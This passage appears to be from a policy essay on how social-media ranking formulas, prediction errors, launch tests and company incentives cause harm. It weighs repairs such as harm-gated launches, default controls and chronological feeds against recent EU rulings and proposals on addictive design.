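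In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on it. The evidence has since improved, with experiments showing that feeds can change political opinions and feelings toward opponents, though usually only slightly. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts made people lonelier and more anxious, which supports Shah's warning about unexpected results.

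Outsiders should mostly concentrate on failures of social alignment, because companies have an incentive to fix the rest themselves. But companies can miss changes that would benefit them. Facebook took up to two years to see that its quality scores kept users active, and outside researchers found rankings that increased the time people spent on X. Vendrov and Nixon suggest that companies underinvest in such research because it is difficult and rivals can use the results for free. Outsiders can therefore help even where a company's interests match its users', provided they publish what they find.

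Better tools do not determine how companies will use them. Vendrov and Nixon warn that software that can reduce anger can also increase it.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Who can act | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | New weights, quality scores, survey answers | Company, or outside software that reranks posts | Harm falls and stays down after retraining |
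| Launch tests | Longer holdouts, harm measures that can block a release | Company, with auditors checking | Harm stops building up from one launch to the next |
| Prediction errors | Calibration audits for each group, repeated after retraining | Company, or auditors with access to its predictions | Predictions match reactions, and harm falls under the same formula |
| Company's incentives | Regulation, liability, competition | Legislators, regulators, courts | Companies adopt repairs that cost them engagement |
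| User demand | Controls, different defaults, resets of follow lists | Users and company | People choose different posts even from an unchanged feed |
| Supply of content | Changed rewards for creators | Company and advertisers | Chronological feeds improve too |

A company that drops engagement from its formula needs a replacement, and one candidate is approval from people who usually disagree. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience were much better in quality than those that attracted only one side. Twitter used a similar method to select user-written notes correcting misleading tweets.

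Survey answers are another candidate, but people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube once addressed this by offering one negative answer and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms also found that a model predicting survey answers worked better on some subjects than on others. If it predicts answers about cats well but is less accurate on politics, where harm is more likely, the company may need to collect extra answers about politics.

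Interventions can also be aimed at the people most exposed to a harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that targeted the 5% of users who saw the most unhealthy content, rather than the average user. This makes sense when a harm is rare overall but serious for a few.

### Letting a harm measure block a launch

Adding a harm measure to launch tests achieves little if the company blocks only changes that clearly increase harm. In a hypothetical example, some changes raise harm by 2%, others have no effect, and the test measures harm with a standard error of 1%. The company could block a change only when the measured increase is more than two standard errors above zero, or it could release a change only when the measured increase is more than two standard errors below 2%.

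| Rule | Harmless changes released | Harmful changes released |
|---|---|---|
| Block if harm has clearly increased | 98% | 50% |
| Release only if the data rule out a 2% increase | 50% | 2% |
| Either rule, with four times as many users | 98% | 2% |

With the smaller test, the company must either release half of the harmful changes or block half of the harmless ones. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error, which gives both rules the same cutoff, a measured increase of 1%. A regulator who requires a harm check should therefore also specify how large an increase the test must be able to detect. Otherwise a company could comply by running tests too small to detect harm.

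Harms that appear only after months still call for long holdouts, however large the launch test is.

### Controls that few people use

Giving users more control respects their differences, but few of them use it. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users adjust their ranking. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Young users told Meta that changing their notification settings felt "overwhelming".

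If a control halves someone's exposure to a harm and 3% of users turn it on, average exposure falls by only 1.5%. If the control is on by default and 35% leave it on, as happened when Instagram tried hiding like counts, average exposure falls by 17.5%. The 1.5% figure will be too low if the people who opt in are the most exposed. Making controls more prominent also helps, and one platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold this way.

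People also use controls against one another, for example by reporting posts they disagree with so that fewer people see them. Some platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

On X, leaving the ranked feed did not reverse its effect on political opinions, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found there. A platform could offer to reset those follows when someone switches feeds, and test this explanation by making the offer to a random half of the people who switch. If opinions moved back only in that half, the follow lists would be the cause, and an intervention would need to change them to reverse the effect.

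### When the harm returns after retraining

A fix can appear to work and then fail. Suppose a platform stops ranking posts by predicted engagement and instead ranks them by how it predicts users would answer a survey asking whether each post was worth their time. Toxic posts fall from 12 per 100 to 6, and the company concludes that the old formula was to blame. It retrains its predictor every week on new survey answers, and six months later the feed shows 10 toxic posts per 100.

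The company should first check whether anyone has changed the formula since the repair, because six months of launches can gradually undo it. If the formula is intact, the company can compare the predictor it saved on the day of the repair with the current one, using old and new posts.

| Predictor | Posts from the month of the change | Posts from this month |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on the day of the change | 6 | 7 |
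| Current | 9 | 10 |

Retraining adds 3 toxic posts whether the predictors rank the old posts or the new ones, and the new posts add 1 whether or not the predictors have been retrained. Because the two effects add up, this is the exceptional case in which Lewontin allowed an outcome to be divided between its causes. So 3 of the 4 toxic posts that came back are due to retraining, and 1 is due to changes in what people write.

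The increase could mean that the predictor has learned something wrong or that it has improved. Suppose it now predicts that 60% of viewers would say a typical toxic post was worth their time. The company can check this by asking a random sample of people who saw such posts.

If only 40% say so, the predictor is wrong, perhaps because people who enjoy insults answer more surveys. The company should collect answers from a more representative group and retrain the predictor, leaving the formula unchanged.

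If 60% say so, the predictor is right. The number originally fell to 6 partly because the first version underestimated how much people like toxic posts, and more accurate predictions will not bring it back down. The problem is then the new objective. This is plausible, since Twitter users who said which tweets they wanted kept most of the attacks on their political opponents. The company would have to add a separate penalty for toxicity and accept that users will be slightly less satisfied.

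The saved predictor is an imperfect comparison because it wasn't trained on this month's topics and may rank posts about them badly for that reason alone. The test still distinguishes between explanations that can't be told apart from the total of 10.

Experiments with browser extensions can't reveal such a relapse, because a few thousand participants hardly affect what a platform's predictors learn and are too few for creators to notice. A company should judge a new formula on all its users, after several rounds of retraining, and keep the old predictor so it can find out what went wrong.

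### Would more competition help?

Some repairs reduce engagement even in the long run, so a company will make them only if its incentives change. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute blame weak competition for the current incentives. People stay on a large platform because everyone they know is there, even if they would prefer a different design. Since users pay nothing, the platform earns more by pleasing advertisers, who want users' attention.

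Cooper and Arnao favor remedies including antitrust enforcement, rules on manipulative design, and interoperability, which would let people on different platforms communicate. They also favor middleware, outside software that ranks a platform's posts in a way the user chooses. The browser extensions in the reranking experiments were a simple form of middleware, but they lacked access to the full pool of candidate posts, which middleware would need to replace the platform's objective properly.

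TikTok is hard to reconcile with the argument that competition would improve feeds. It broke into a concentrated market, and YouTube and Instagram responded by copying its engagement-driven feed. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok competed on finding better ways to maximize engagement, which benefits advertisers much more than users. If so, new competitors probably won't improve feeds as long as they earn money from attention too. Competition is more likely to help if it makes leaving easy, because a platform would then lose users who regret the time they spend there. Where users are hooked and don't want to leave, competition could make feeds worse.

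Rules that apply to every platform keep companies from losing users to less careful rivals. Korinek proposed a US agency that could order companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and could run its own audits and experiments. These powers would help most with prediction errors and launch tests, which outsiders currently can't examine.

### What the European Union is asking for

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to this approach. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess how the design of their recommender systems contributes to serious risks for society, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A company has to deal with the harm whether it comes from the formula, the predictors or the way people use them.

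The European Commission's preliminary findings in 2026 include three about addictive design and repetitive recommendations. None of the three is a final decision.

| Date | Platform | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion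 if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the upper end of its reported hope for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025.

The July finding addresses the objective more directly. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

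The phrase "less engagement-oriented" is also hard to enforce, because it could apply to any of the four levels of objective. Meta could lower the weight on predicted comments and still release whichever version of the feed keeps people scrolling longest in launch tests. Over time, choosing versions this way might restore much of the behavior that the new weights had removed. A more precise order would cover both the formula and the measures Meta uses to approve changes.

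The November finding concerns how users' behavior affects what they see next. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Better prediction might not solve this, because if a sad teenager watches sad videos to the end, a feed that predicted viewing time perfectly would recommend more of them.

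TikTok's main countermeasure is software that breaks up runs of similar videos. This changes the objective by overriding predicted interest for the sake of variety. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. To support its risk rating, TikTok reports how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on topics such as self-harm. The variety software handles videos that those rules allow, so the number of removals does not show whether someone still receives a fifth sad video in a row.

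Isola also criticizes TikTok for judging its user tools by how many people adopt them. The relevant measure is how often and for how long people receive harmful runs of videos. An auditor could measure this by having test accounts linger on a few sad videos and counting the similar videos that follow, with the variety software on and off. The test would show whether the software works, but not whether the formula or the predictors caused the problem.

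### Two new European proposals

The Commission has also proposed two laws, which still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The first, the EU KIDS Act, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children aged 13 to 15 could use only "mini accounts" created by their parents, for up to an hour a day. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, many of which regulate how companies design services for children.

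Article 28 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to protect minors. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that article include adapting recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. An age limit instead removes the child from the system. This helps whether the harm comes from business objectives or learned behavior, but the child also loses the system's benefits, and people over the limit get no protection.

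The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, covers adults too. It contains nearly twenty new obligations for businesses, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. It would also let people switch off features such as endless scrolling, The Brussels Times reports in *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

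Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence on controls supports this objection, as does the Commission's case against TikTok and Meta, in which it faulted both companies for offering time limits that people could easily dismiss. Turning endless scrolling off by default, as the Commission asked Meta to do, would reach many more people than an off switch that users have to look for.

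### Do mandated chronological feeds aim at the right cause?

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. New York and California went further for minors, passing laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform shows a child an "addictive feed". Both laws define such feeds mainly by their use of information about the user to select or order posts. The obvious way for platforms to comply is to show the child a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

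These rules target personalization instead of engagement. A feed that shows everyone in a country the most-watched videos uses no profiling, but it still ranks by engagement. TikTok filled the non-personalized feed it introduced in Europe in 2023 with popular videos. Such a feed would not adapt to a sad teenager's interest in sad videos, but it could still favor whatever provokes the most people. The rules can also exclude better objectives, because a platform needs user data to predict which posts each person would find worthwhile.

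A chronological feed removes both the ranking formula and the predictors, so legislators can require such a feed without knowing which of the two causes the harm. Whether it helps depends on the harm. Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so it is a reasonable response to compulsive use but a poor one to misinformation. There is little sign that it would reduce polarization or reverse changes in political opinion.

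The case for mandating a chronological feed is stronger for children who are just joining a platform than for adults who have used it for years. New users have no follow list shaped by earlier ranking, so a chronological feed would not carry over that ranking's effects. But the platform could still shape the list by suggesting accounts to follow, and it could use notifications to bring children back more often. A law that regulates only the order of posts gives the company a reason to move its optimization to suggestions and notifications.

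The default also matters. Under the European rule, users get the personalized feed until they turn it off, and few are likely to do so. In New York and California, children get the non-personalized feed unless a parent changes it. If the aim is to reduce compulsive use, the American design should reach far more of the people it is meant to protect.

For most other harms, a chronological feed is better as a fallback than as the main remedy. Legislators could require it when a company fails to show that its ranked feed does less harm than the chronological one. To show this, the company would have to assign users to the two feeds at random and measure harm for long enough to capture the effects of retraining and creators' responses. The company could keep ranking posts if a better objective or corrected predictors enabled it to pass this test.
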